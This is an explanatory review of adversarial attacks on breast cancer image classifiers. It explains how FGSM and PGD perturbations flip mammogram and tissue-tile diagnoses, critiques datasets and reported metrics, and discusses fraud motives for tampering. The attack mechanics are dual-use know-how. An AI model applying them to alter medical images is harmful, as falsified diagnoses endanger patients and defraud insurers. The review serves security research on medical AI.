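# Adversarial attacks on breast cancer image classifiers: histology and mammography

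## What a cancer classifier computes and how a small change can reverse it

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes the software give a wrong answer, though the image looks the same to a person. Breast cancer classifiers read mammograms or histology images. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, which clinics use mainly to screen women who have no symptoms. A histology image shows a thin, stained slice of breast tissue under a microscope, which a pathologist reads to decide whether a suspicious growth is cancer. Developers have trained programs to sort both kinds of image into "cancer" and "not cancer", and researchers have found that changes too small to see can reverse the answer. For example, *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) describes an image of a malignant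 tumour altered so that the model predicts a benign one.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 grey levels, which software usually rescales to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so one grey level is about 0.004. Mammograms have no colour, but developers often copy the grey values into all three colour channels so that they can start from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. A digitised tissue slide is too large to process whole, so developers cut it into small squares called tiles, which the program labels one at a time.

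Most of the programs in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes the image through a series of layers. The early layers slide small grids of numbers, called weights, across the picture, multiplying and adding at each position, so that a given grid produces a large value wherever a certain edge or texture occurs. Pooling layers shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer multiplies whatever remains by a final set of weights and adds it all up into a single score, *s*. A function called the sigmoid squeezes that score into a number between 0 and 1:

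$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, a score of 2.94 gives 0.95, and a score of −2.94 gives 0.05. Some developers instead build two outputs, one per class, as Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) did in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* for a program that detects tumour cells in tiles of breast tissue. The result is the same, because *p* depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that 95 out of 100 images with *p* = 0.95 show cancer, although people tend to read *p* as the probability of cancer.

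Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds in images with known labels and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a cancer scored at 95% has a loss of 0.05 and one scored at 5% has a loss of 3.0. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

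The program outputs "cancer" if *p* is above a chosen threshold and "not cancer" if it is below. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program labels as cancer, and specificity is the share of cancer-free images that it labels as cancer-free. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it can be used to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the classifier scores a random cancer image above a random non-cancer image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

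Papers on attacks most often report accuracy, the share of all images that get the right label, but accuracy depends heavily on the mix of images. If 5 of 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a program that always outputs "not cancer" reaches 99.5% accuracy with a sensitivity of zero. Any two-class accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a program that always gives the majority answer. Foote and colleagues had 1,157 tiles with tumour cells and 878 without, so always answering "tumour" would be 57% accurate. Before any attack, their network reached 89% accuracy, well above this baseline, and an AUC of 0.96.

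The mammogram model in *Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier* (Yilmaz, 2020) may never have learned to tell normal images from cancerous ones. Yilmaz used 100 images, 70 of them from healthy women, training the model on 90 and testing it on 10. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was 70%, and a model that always answered "normal" would score the same on a set with that mix. With ten test images, a single changed answer moves accuracy by ten points.

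### Perturbations, and who can make them

People were evading classifiers before neural networks became good at images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the practice through spam filters in 2004 to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's own gradients to search for the most harmful change to an input. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image *x*, they searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network give *x* + *r* a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel between black and white. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One program they tested, which classified images as car or no car, stopped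 recognising cars after changes that were hard to see.

Random noise of a similar size does not have the same effect as an adversarial change. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of 0.058 per pixel to make a small network misclassify every image in its training set. Random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. A classifier's ability to handle grainy images is therefore not evidence that it can withstand an attack.

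An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Later work mostly fixes the perturbation size, written ε, in advance. It is the most that any pixel may change, as a fraction of the full brightness range, so ε = 0.004 allows one grey level up or down at every pixel. This limit is a proxy for invisibility. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted it as a natural notion of similarity between images and left more complete measures of what people notice to future research. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) makes a clinically important distinction between bounded perturbations and software that paints a lesion into a scan or removes one. A bounded perturbation leaves the medical content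 of the image alone, so a diseased breast still looks diseased and only the program's output changes. Adding or removing a lesion also changes what a radiologist would see.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and either queries the model or uses a surrogate model, a substitute that the attacker trains or downloads in the hope that a perturbation made on it will also fool the target. This carry-over is called transfer. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. They justify the strong white-box assumption as a test against the worst case.

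All of these attacks alter an image given to a finished model, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the data the model learns from. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that a person who only supplies images can influence the output without tampering with the model or the computers that run it.

### The one-step attack and the arithmetic behind it

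The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image as a list of numbers, *y* its label, θ the model's weights and *J* the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓ*J*, has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The procedure that computes gradients for training also computes this one, with the weights fixed and the pixels variable. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Multiplying by ε then moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed, up or down, whichever raises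 the loss.

We can see why this works so well in a classifier with no hidden layers, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. If each pixel can change by at most ε, an attacker lowers the score of a cancer image most by reducing every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight, so with *n* pixels and a mean absolute weight *m*, the score falls by ε × *m* × *n*.

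Suppose *n* = 150,528, *m* = 0.01 and ε = 0.004. Changing one pixel value by ε moves the score by only 0.00004, but changing all of them can lower it by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 6.0. If the model called an image malignant at 95%, the score would fall from 2.94 to about −3.08, and *p* would fall to about 4%. Nobody would notice the change, because ε is about one grey level. Changing only half of the values by this amount would bring *p* down to about 50%.

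If the signs are random instead, as in ordinary noise of the same strength, about half of the contributions are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical net shift is 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.016, which changes the 95% probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The aligned change has about 388 times the effect of the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

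The weights in this example are invented but not extreme. If their signs are mixed at random and pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, weights of 0.01 typically give scores about two above or below zero, a range in which a working classifier might well operate. The result depends on the weights staying the same size as the image gets larger. If a model spread the same total weight over more pixels, the shift would not grow.

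Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is tolerable on digits, which are nearly pure black and white, but would be obvious on a mammogram. For a linear model, FGSM gives the worst possible change within the limit. Adding one fixed pattern pushes any image towards the first class, and subtracting it pushes any image towards the second.

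Deep networks are only partly like this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed their fragility to being too linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation. Common networks consist of many flat pieces joined at creases, and the output is exactly linear within each piece. If the explanation held in full, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more creases than a random direction. The sum over many small aligned changes is still the best short account of how an invisible change can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Theorists were still working on the question in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* addressed convolutional networks.

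### Many small steps

Because the network bends, the direction that was best at the start may be a poor one by the time every pixel has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the reference attack, takes smaller steps and recalculates after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after *t* steps is *x*ᵗ, and α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε. *S* is the set of allowed perturbations, here all those that change no pixel by more than ε. After every step, the projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. With ε = 0.004, a pixel that began at 0.500 can end anywhere from 0.496 to 0.504. Attackers commonly start from a random point inside the range and may run the procedure several times, keeping the best result.

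*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) uses typical PGD settings, with ten steps of ε/4 each. Ten such steps in the same direction would move a pixel two and a half times as far as the limit allows, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit. On a model for brain scans with ε = 0.002, FGSM cut accuracy from 93.6% to 56.4%, and PGD cut it to 24.3%. Testing with only the one-step attack would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

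Nobody can say in general how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images of digits and small photographs, and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is evidence from small images, not a proof, but the field has largely accepted it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for judging defences. Mądry and colleagues also trained more resistant models on images produced by PGD, a method known as adversarial training.

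### When the only wrong answer is the opposite one

Much of the early research used photographs with ten or a thousand possible labels. With that many labels, an attacker can aim for a particular wrong one (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong one (an untargeted attack), and many errors are mild, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. When the only labels are "cancer" and "not cancer", the two kinds of attack are the same, because every error gives the opposite diagnosis.

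With two classes, reported accuracy after an attack can also mislead, because it depends on whether *y* in the formula is the model's predicted label or the true label. If the attack uses predicted labels and reverses every prediction, right or wrong, accuracy after the attack is one minus accuracy before it. If the only change is to use true labels, and the attack again succeeds on every image, the images that the model already had wrong stay wrong and accuracy falls to zero.

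Joel and colleagues tested three models, each of which sorts lesions into cancerous and non-cancerous, on test sets with equal numbers of both. At their largest ε of 0.006, PGD gave these results:

| Images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.41% | 25.64% | 101.05% |
| Mammograms | 76.43% | 23.57% | 100.00% |
| Brain MRI | 93.64% | 6.36% | 100.00% |

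Two of the three sums are exactly 100, as expected if the attack moved each image away from the model's own first answer and succeeded every time. The 23.57% accuracy that remains for mammograms would then come from images the model originally got wrong, not from resistance to the attack. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* compares accuracy at ε = 0.004 (25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography, 6.4% for MRI). At that ε, the attack had already reversed practically every answer of both the mammogram and MRI models. The MRI figure is lower because that model was more accurate before the attack, so it does not show that the MRI model is the most fragile. A fairer comparison would use the share of answers that the attack changes, or the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

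Images that score near the threshold need the smallest changes to reverse the classifier's answer. In the mammogram set, Joel and colleagues found that a perturbation below 0.00025, about a sixteenth of one grey level, changed the answer for a fifth of the images. Excluding those images raised the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.4% to 80.1%, so the images that are easiest to attack are also somewhat more likely to be misclassified without an attack. Saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit file, which rounds to whole grey levels, would erase changes of that size, but an attacker could easily use a larger one. Finlayson and colleagues add that specialists disagree on borderline cases, which makes tampering with them hard to prove afterwards.

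A missed cancer goes untreated while it grows, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* identifies this delay as the main danger of a manipulated result. A false alarm leads to further tests, worry, expense and, at worst, unnecessary treatment. Yilmaz mentions the loss of a breast. Bortsova and colleagues note that a dishonest provider might want false referrals and unnecessary prescriptions. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* includes healthcare providers and insurers among those harmed by false results.

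Clinics can set the threshold to reflect this difference. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensible rule is to report "cancer" whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. This lower threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a cancer but easier to cause a false alarm. In the linear example above, hiding a cancer that scores 95% now takes a shift of 5.9, or one full grey level on every pixel value. Raising a false alarm on a healthy image that scores 1% takes a shift of only 1.65, a little over a quarter as much.

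Accuracy does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. If a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 cancer images and 90 of 100 healthy images, its accuracy is 90%. An attack that makes it miss 60 more cancers lowers its sensitivity to 30% and leaves its specificity at 90%. An attack that instead causes 60 more false alarms does not change sensitivity, but accuracy falls to 60% in both cases. Joel and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the new errors on mammograms were missed cancers.

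In one experiment, Foote and colleagues measured missed cancers alone. They computed a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern for use on many images, from tiles that contained tumour, and added it to 376 new tumour tiles that their network had labelled correctly. The network then labelled 319 of them (84.8%) "no tumour". They did not add the pattern to tumour-free tiles, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

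## The breast image datasets that serve as targets

Most published attacks on breast cancer classifiers use images that researchers downloaded or took from one hospital's archive. Depending on the collection, a cancer label may come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the suspicious tissue, or may record only that a radiologist found the image suspicious. In several tissue collections, the "cancer-free" images also come from women with breast cancer.

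The table lists the main collections. *VinDr-Mammo* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compiles the sizes of most of the mammogram sets. *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* (Lee, Gimenez and colleagues, 2017) describes CBIS-DDSM, a cleaned-up subset of the older DDSM. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) introduces PatchCamelyon and describes Camelyon16 and BreakHis.

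| Dataset | Size | Origin | What "cancer" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDSM | 2,620 exams, 10,480 scanned films | Four US institutions | Malignant on pathology |
| CBIS-DDSM | 753 calcification cases, 891 mass cases | Selected from DDSM | Malignant lesion, as against a benign one |
| INbreast | 115 exams, 410 digital images | Portugal | Radiologist's grade of suspicion |
| VinDr-Mammo | 5,000 exams, 20,000 digital images | Two hospitals in Hanoi | Radiologists' grade of suspicion |
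| Pittsburgh cohort (private) | 1,284 women, 4,346 digital images | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | Cancer proven by biopsy |
| Camelyon16 | 400 whole slides | Two centres | Breast cancer that has spread to a lymph node |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 tiles, 96 × 96 pixels | Cut from Camelyon16 | Tumour in the central 32 × 32 pixels |
| TUPAC16 | 500 training slides | Breast tumours | No such label; the task is to score how fast a tumour grows |
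| BreakHis | 7,909 microscope images, 700 × 460 pixels | 82 patients | Malignant tumour, as against a benign one |
| PanNuke (breast part) | About 2,350 tiles, 256 × 256 pixels | Slides from several sources | Cancer cells, marked nucleus by nucleus |
| Invasive ductal carcinoma tiles | 277,524 tiles, 50 × 50 pixels | 162 slides | Tile from an area of invasive ductal carcinoma, the commonest breast cancer |

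### Labels on mammograms

The cancer labels in DDSM, CBIS-DDSM and the Pittsburgh cohort are based on biopsies. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* reports that 366 women in the Pittsburgh cohort had biopsy-proven cancer and the other 918 remained cancer-free for at least a year. In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) used a cohort with the same counts, which they call "Institution A", along with CMMD, a public Chinese collection in which 1,310 of 1,775 patients have cancer.

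CBIS-DDSM covers only breasts with a mass (a lump) or calcifications (specks of calcium). A classifier trained on it learns to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, which is a different task from finding the few cancers among thousands of normal breasts.

VinDr-Mammo has no biopsy results. Two radiologists graded each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, and a third settled disagreements. Grade 1 means nothing to report, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of malignancy. Researchers then have to choose which grades count as cancer. *Mammo-AGE*, a study that estimates a breast's age from a mammogram, counts only grade 5, which covers 113 of the collection's 10,000 breasts. *Improving Normal/Abnormal and Benign/Malignant Classifications in Mammography with ROI-Stratified Deep Learning* counts grades 4 and 5 as malignant, which adds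 381 breasts for a total of 494. Many grade 4 findings prove benign on biopsy. When grade 4 is labeled malignant, an attack that changes a classifier's answer from malignant to benign counts as a success even if benign is correct.

INbreast also relies on radiologists' grades, and it is small. The review *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* recommends it for validating or fine-tuning models, not for training large ones from scratch.

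The DDSM images are scans of X-ray film from several scanners, while the INbreast, VinDr-Mammo and Pittsburgh images came from digital detectors. Lee and colleagues converted the scans to a common brightness scale and dropped 339 images in which the mass was not clearly visible. A classifier may come to depend on the grain and contrast of film, so a result on DDSM needs repeating on digital images before anyone applies it to a modern clinic.

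Mixing collections can also make the classes differ in file processing. *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* took its normal mammograms from DDSM and its abnormal ones from CBIS-DDSM, whose files Lee and colleagues had decoded and converted again. A network might separate the classes by this processing instead of by tissue, and we would then learn little from an attack on it about how it recognises cancer.

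### Labels on tissue

Camelyon16 slides show sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that a spreading tumour would reach, rather than breast tissue. They come from women already diagnosed with breast cancer. An attack on a classifier trained on these slides makes it miss or falsely detect the spread of a known cancer, which would affect the choice of treatment more than it would affect the original diagnosis.

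PatchCamelyon cuts those slides into tiles about 93 micrometres wide. A tile is labelled positive if its central 32 × 32 pixels, one ninth of its area, contain at least one pixel of tumour, so a tile can be mostly tumour and still be labelled negative. Some labels therefore depend on a few pixels at the edge of a tumour, and reversing a classifier's answer on such a tile means less than reversing it on a tile full of cancer cells.

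The tiles are also harder to classify than average, because the creators used a small network to reject many of the easy ones during sampling. Hard tiles tend to score near the threshold, where answers flip most easily, so attacks probably succeed more often on PatchCamelyon than they would on ordinary lymph node tissue. The sampling also produced duplicate tiles, so Jaiswal, Panshin and colleagues (2019) used a version without them in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Cancer Detection of Lymph Node Metastases*.

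BreakHis contains images of benign and malignant tumours but has no class for healthy tissue. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* uses 644 benign and 903 malignant images from it, so a classifier that always answered "malignant" would be 58% accurate.

The organisers of TUPAC16 wanted programs that predict how fast a breast tumour grows, so researchers who need two classes have to create them. Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, took 125,000 tiles from 500 slides of a breast tumour growth benchmark, half from tumours and half from unaffected areas. They do not explain who marked the tumours. PanNuke's labels are for individual cell nuclei, so each study must also choose how many cancerous nuclei make a tile cancerous. The invasive ductal carcinoma tiles already have two classes, with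 about 28% positive, but the negative tiles come from the same cancer patients as the positive ones.

### Why researchers keep choosing them

Researchers choose PCam largely because it is convenient. The project page, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)* by basveeling, describes it as a simple two-class task akin to CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), on which researchers developed many attack methods. The compressed files are under 8 gigabytes, a model trains in a couple of hours on one graphics processor, and the data are free to use. TensorFlow's *patch_camelyon* page lists the set in the software library's catalogue, so users can load it with a line or two of code.

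CBIS-DDSM was created for similar reasons. DDSM had long been public, but its images were in an obsolete format that only a program from 1993 could open. Lee and colleagues converted the files, cropped each lesion into its own image and divided the cases into fixed training and test sets. They hoped a standard dataset would let researchers compare their methods, since most earlier systems had used private data or unspecified parts of public collections.

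Two-class images of modest size also suit pre-trained networks. Jaiswal and colleagues enlarged the PatchCamelyon tiles from 96 to 224 pixels a side because their pre-trained networks expected that size. Hao and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained only its last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers after it. Anyone can therefore download most of the weights in such a classifier, which helps an attacker build a surrogate model.

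### Shrinking, enlarging and cropping

A full-size Pittsburgh mammogram can measure 4096 × 3328 pixels, or 13.6 million values. Shrinking it to 224 × 224 leaves about 50,000, and each pixel then covers more than a millimetre of the detector. A single speck of calcium is often smaller than that, and calcifications were the sign of cancer in 27% of the cohort's positive cases. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* kept more detail, using 1728 × 1408 pixels in its larger version.

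Shrinking also changes what an attacker has to do. Many experiments alter the small copy just before it enters the network, but a hospital stores the full-size file. An attacker who can reach only the stored file needs a change that survives the shrinking, which is feasible. If the software averages blocks of pixels, adding the same amount to every pixel in a block shifts the average by that amount. An attacker who knows the resizing method can also compute gradients through it. Experiments on small copies leave out the resizing step, so they do not show that the change would work, or stay invisible, at full size.

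Enlarging a tile causes the opposite problem. A PatchCamelyon tile enlarged to 224 pixels per side has more than five times as many colour values as the original, so a perturbation computed on it can contain detail too fine for the original tile to store.

The number of brightness levels in a file also affects whether it can store a small perturbation. Hao and colleagues attacked with ε = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit file. Such a file would lose the change, but mammogram files often use 16 bits, which allow up to 65,536 levels.

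A ready-made CBIS-DDSM crop shows a lesion that someone has already found, and the lesion fills the frame. Software that reads whole mammograms has to find the lesion first, a step that an attack on a crop doesn't test. A positive crop also may not show cancer. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 52,444 crops and counted a crop as positive if a radiologist had marked the area for follow-up. Of all the crops, 46% were positive, but only 2.2% came from confirmed cancers.

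### The same patient in training and test

A test is fair only if the model did not train on any images from the test patients. Tiles from one slide share staining, scanner and tumour, and two views of one breast show the same lesion. If a developer splits the data by image rather than by patient, these related images end up in both the training and test sets. This problem, called data leakage, can let the model score well by recognising the patient.

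In *AI slipping on tiles* (2019), Bussola and colleagues found that digital pathology results were inflated whenever tiles from one patient or tissue sample fell in both the training and the test set. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports inflation of up to 41%. Many of the studies that Bussola and colleagues examined had separated patients correctly, but a significant number did not mention doing so. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) raises the same concern about hospitals, because current pathology foundation models, large networks pre-trained on many slides, still pick up signs of which institution supplied the tissue.

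The leakage can be extensive. Kovalev and Voynov took an average of 250 tiles per slide and split them 80/20, and they mention no separation by patient. If they split at random, a typical validation tile had about 200 tiles from its own slide in the training set. Random splitting by image poses a similar risk in BreakHis, which has almost 100 images per patient on average. *Offloading the computational complexity of transfer learning with generic features*, a study of mammogram classifiers, split 1,229 CBIS-DDSM images with a standard library function that shuffles images individually by default. With that method, two views per lesion and an 80/20 split, about 80% of test images would have their other view in the training set.

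Lee and colleagues split the masses and calcifications in CBIS-DDSM into training and test sets separately. Some cases contain both, so merging the official splits can put one woman's images in both training and test. PatchCamelyon's splits share no slides, and the Pittsburgh researchers split their data by patient.

Leakage can make an attack look more or less effective than it is. It raises clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered images, so the drop after an attack looks larger than it would without leakage. It may also make the model more confident on test images, which could make attacks look less effective, since Kovalev and Voynov found that attacks succeeded far less often when the original confidence was above 95%. In black-box experiments, a surrogate trained on the same patients as the target probably resembles it more closely than a real attacker's surrogate would, which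 would inflate the measured transfer.

### Balanced tests and real screening

Half of the tiles in PatchCamelyon are positive, and 46% of the cases in CBIS-DDSM are malignant. Recent work still uses balanced data. *MammoDiff* (Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues, 2026) tested a mammogram method on 304 images, 153 of which showed cancer. Cancer is much rarer in screening. Woo and colleagues cite one to five cancers for every 1,000 women screened, with about 100 women called back for more tests. The *Mammo-AGE* data include 58,983 exams from a large US screening collection, of which 553 (0.9%) led to a cancer diagnosis within a year.

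This difference changes the harm a given attack does. Nguyen and colleagues cite screening figures of 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 exams, a sensitivity of 86.9% and a recall rate of about 11%. Suppose a classifier matches these figures on 10,000 women. It finds 51 of about 59 cancers (51 divided by 0.869). It recalls 1,100 women, of whom 1,049 are healthy, and correctly clears the other 8,892 healthy women. Suppose an attack then reverses 10% of the correct answers in each group and leaves the wrong ones alone. The table compares the result with that for a balanced test set, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

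| | Balanced test set | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 5,000 | 59 |
| People without cancer | 5,000 | 9,941 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Additional missed cancers | about 435 | about 5 |
| Additional false alarms | about 447 | about 889 |

Accuracy falls by about nine points in both cases. In the balanced set, the new errors are split almost evenly between missed cancers and false alarms, but in screening there are more than 170 new false alarms for each new missed cancer.

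A clinic would probably soon notice the attack in the table, because it would raise recalls from 1,100 to about 1,984. If the attacker hid the same five cancers but did not alter the healthy women's images, recalls would fall from 1,100 to 1,095 and detected cancers from 51 to 46. Chance alone could easily produce changes of that size, so the clinic might not notice this attack.

### From a tile to a slide, and from an image to an exam

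Tissue measuring 20 by 15 millimetres would fill roughly 34,000 PatchCamelyon tiles, and a program has to combine its answers for all of them into one result for the slide. The rule for combining them determines what a tile-level flip rate means for a patient's diagnosis.

The simplest rule for scoring a slide is to take its highest tile score, so that one positive tile makes the whole slide positive. Veeling and colleagues applied this rule within single BreakHis images, giving each image the highest score among 1,000 random crops. To hide a cancer under this rule, an attacker must flip every tile that the program correctly called tumour. If each flip succeeds 90% of the time and there are 20 such tiles, all 20 flip only 12% of the time, assuming that successes are independent. They probably aren't, since tiles from one tumour look alike, but the chance of flipping all of them still can't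 exceed the chance of flipping the hardest one. To cause a false alarm, the attacker needs to flip only one clean tile. Under this rule, a tile experiment therefore tends to overstate how easily an attacker could hide cancer on a slide and understate how easily one could cause a false alarm. Many slide programs instead look for clusters of positive tiles or pass the tile results to a second model, and these need separate tests.

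Mammograms raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A standard exam has four images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. In the reader study that *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes, radiologists judged each breast after seeing all the views. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* also compares a model with radiologists breast by breast. If a program flags a breast when either view looks malignant, an attacker must change both views to hide a cancer. If it averages the two scores, the attacker can change both views a little or one view about twice as much. In the earlier linear example, where a shift of one grey level moved a score from 2.94 to −3.08, altering one of two such views would bring the average to −0.07, barely below the threshold. A flip rate measured on single mammograms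 therefore gives the risk to one image, while the risk to the patient's result depends on how the program combines the views and how many the attacker can alter.

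## Records of fraud, hospital security and clinical use: who could attack and how

Someone attacking a cancer classifier needs a reason to alter the image and a chance to do it before the software analyzes it. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that both exist in medicine, especially in the United States. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the argument to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*.

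### Why medicine might attract attackers

Many American doctors earn more by performing more procedures because they are paid for each one. In a 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. They predict that insurers, which already screen claims with software, will start refusing to pay until an algorithm has confirmed the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles until the insurer's program labelled them melanoma. A breast clinic paid per biopsy could do the same with benign mammograms.

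Insurers would have the opposite temptation if government rules required them to pay for surgery whenever a program confirmed a disease. They could then perturb mildly positive images to avoid paying.

Drug companies have even more money at stake. A new cancer drug brings in a median of $1.67 billion in its first four years, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. Regulators accept some measurements from scans, such as how much a tumour has shrunk, as evidence that a drug works. If a regulator used a classifier to make those measurements, a company could perturb the scans taken after treatment. The images would still come from the right patients, and they would look normal even if the company later published them.

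Hospitals also change their software slowly. In 2013 most still recorded diagnoses with a code list from 1978, although its replacement dated from 1990. Switching cost large centres up to $20 million each. A vulnerable classifier could therefore stay in use for years after researchers had found a fix.

To show that the attacks were technically possible, the 2018 team trained three classifiers on public images, one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one to detect melanoma in skin photographs. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. White-box PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02 (about five grey levels) reduced all three accuracies to zero. When the team instead transferred perturbations from a separately trained network of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eyes, 15.1% for chests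 and 37.9% for skin. The experiment shows that ordinary medical classifiers are vulnerable to a standard attack, but it did not test whether a doctor or a company would mount one, and it included no breast images.

### Easier ways to commit fraud

Fraud in American health care is large. The 2018 paper cites an estimate of as much as $272 billion for 2011, and the *Science* article calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry. Both cite the same 2014 article in the medical journal *BMJ*, so the second figure doesn't corroborate the first.

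Prosecutions give smaller but firmer numbers. In the 2025 national operation, the Justice Department charged 324 people over schemes with an intended loss of more than $14.6 billion (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas*, 2025). The 2026 operation brought charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in alleged fraud (Department of Labor OIG, *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged*, 2026). These are accusations, and the totals depend on which cases prosecutors bring in a given year, so the lower dollar total for 2026 does not show that fraud fell.

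The cases also show how people commit fraud now. The law firm Sidley, in *DOJ’s 2026 Health Care Fraud Takedown Highlights Increased Coordination and Data-Driven Enforcement* (2026), lists unnecessary services, services never provided and opioid distribution among the alleged schemes. None of these requires fooling an image classifier. A clinic can bill for a test it never did, or enter the code for a more expensive one. Someone who has broken into a hospital's records can change the words of a report without knowing anything about neural networks.

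The examples in the *Science* article are about billing codes too. In one, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the claim. It recommended billing for the component illnesses instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code in such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the combination to get past the insurer's checks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues see practices like this as a forerunner of adversarial attacks.

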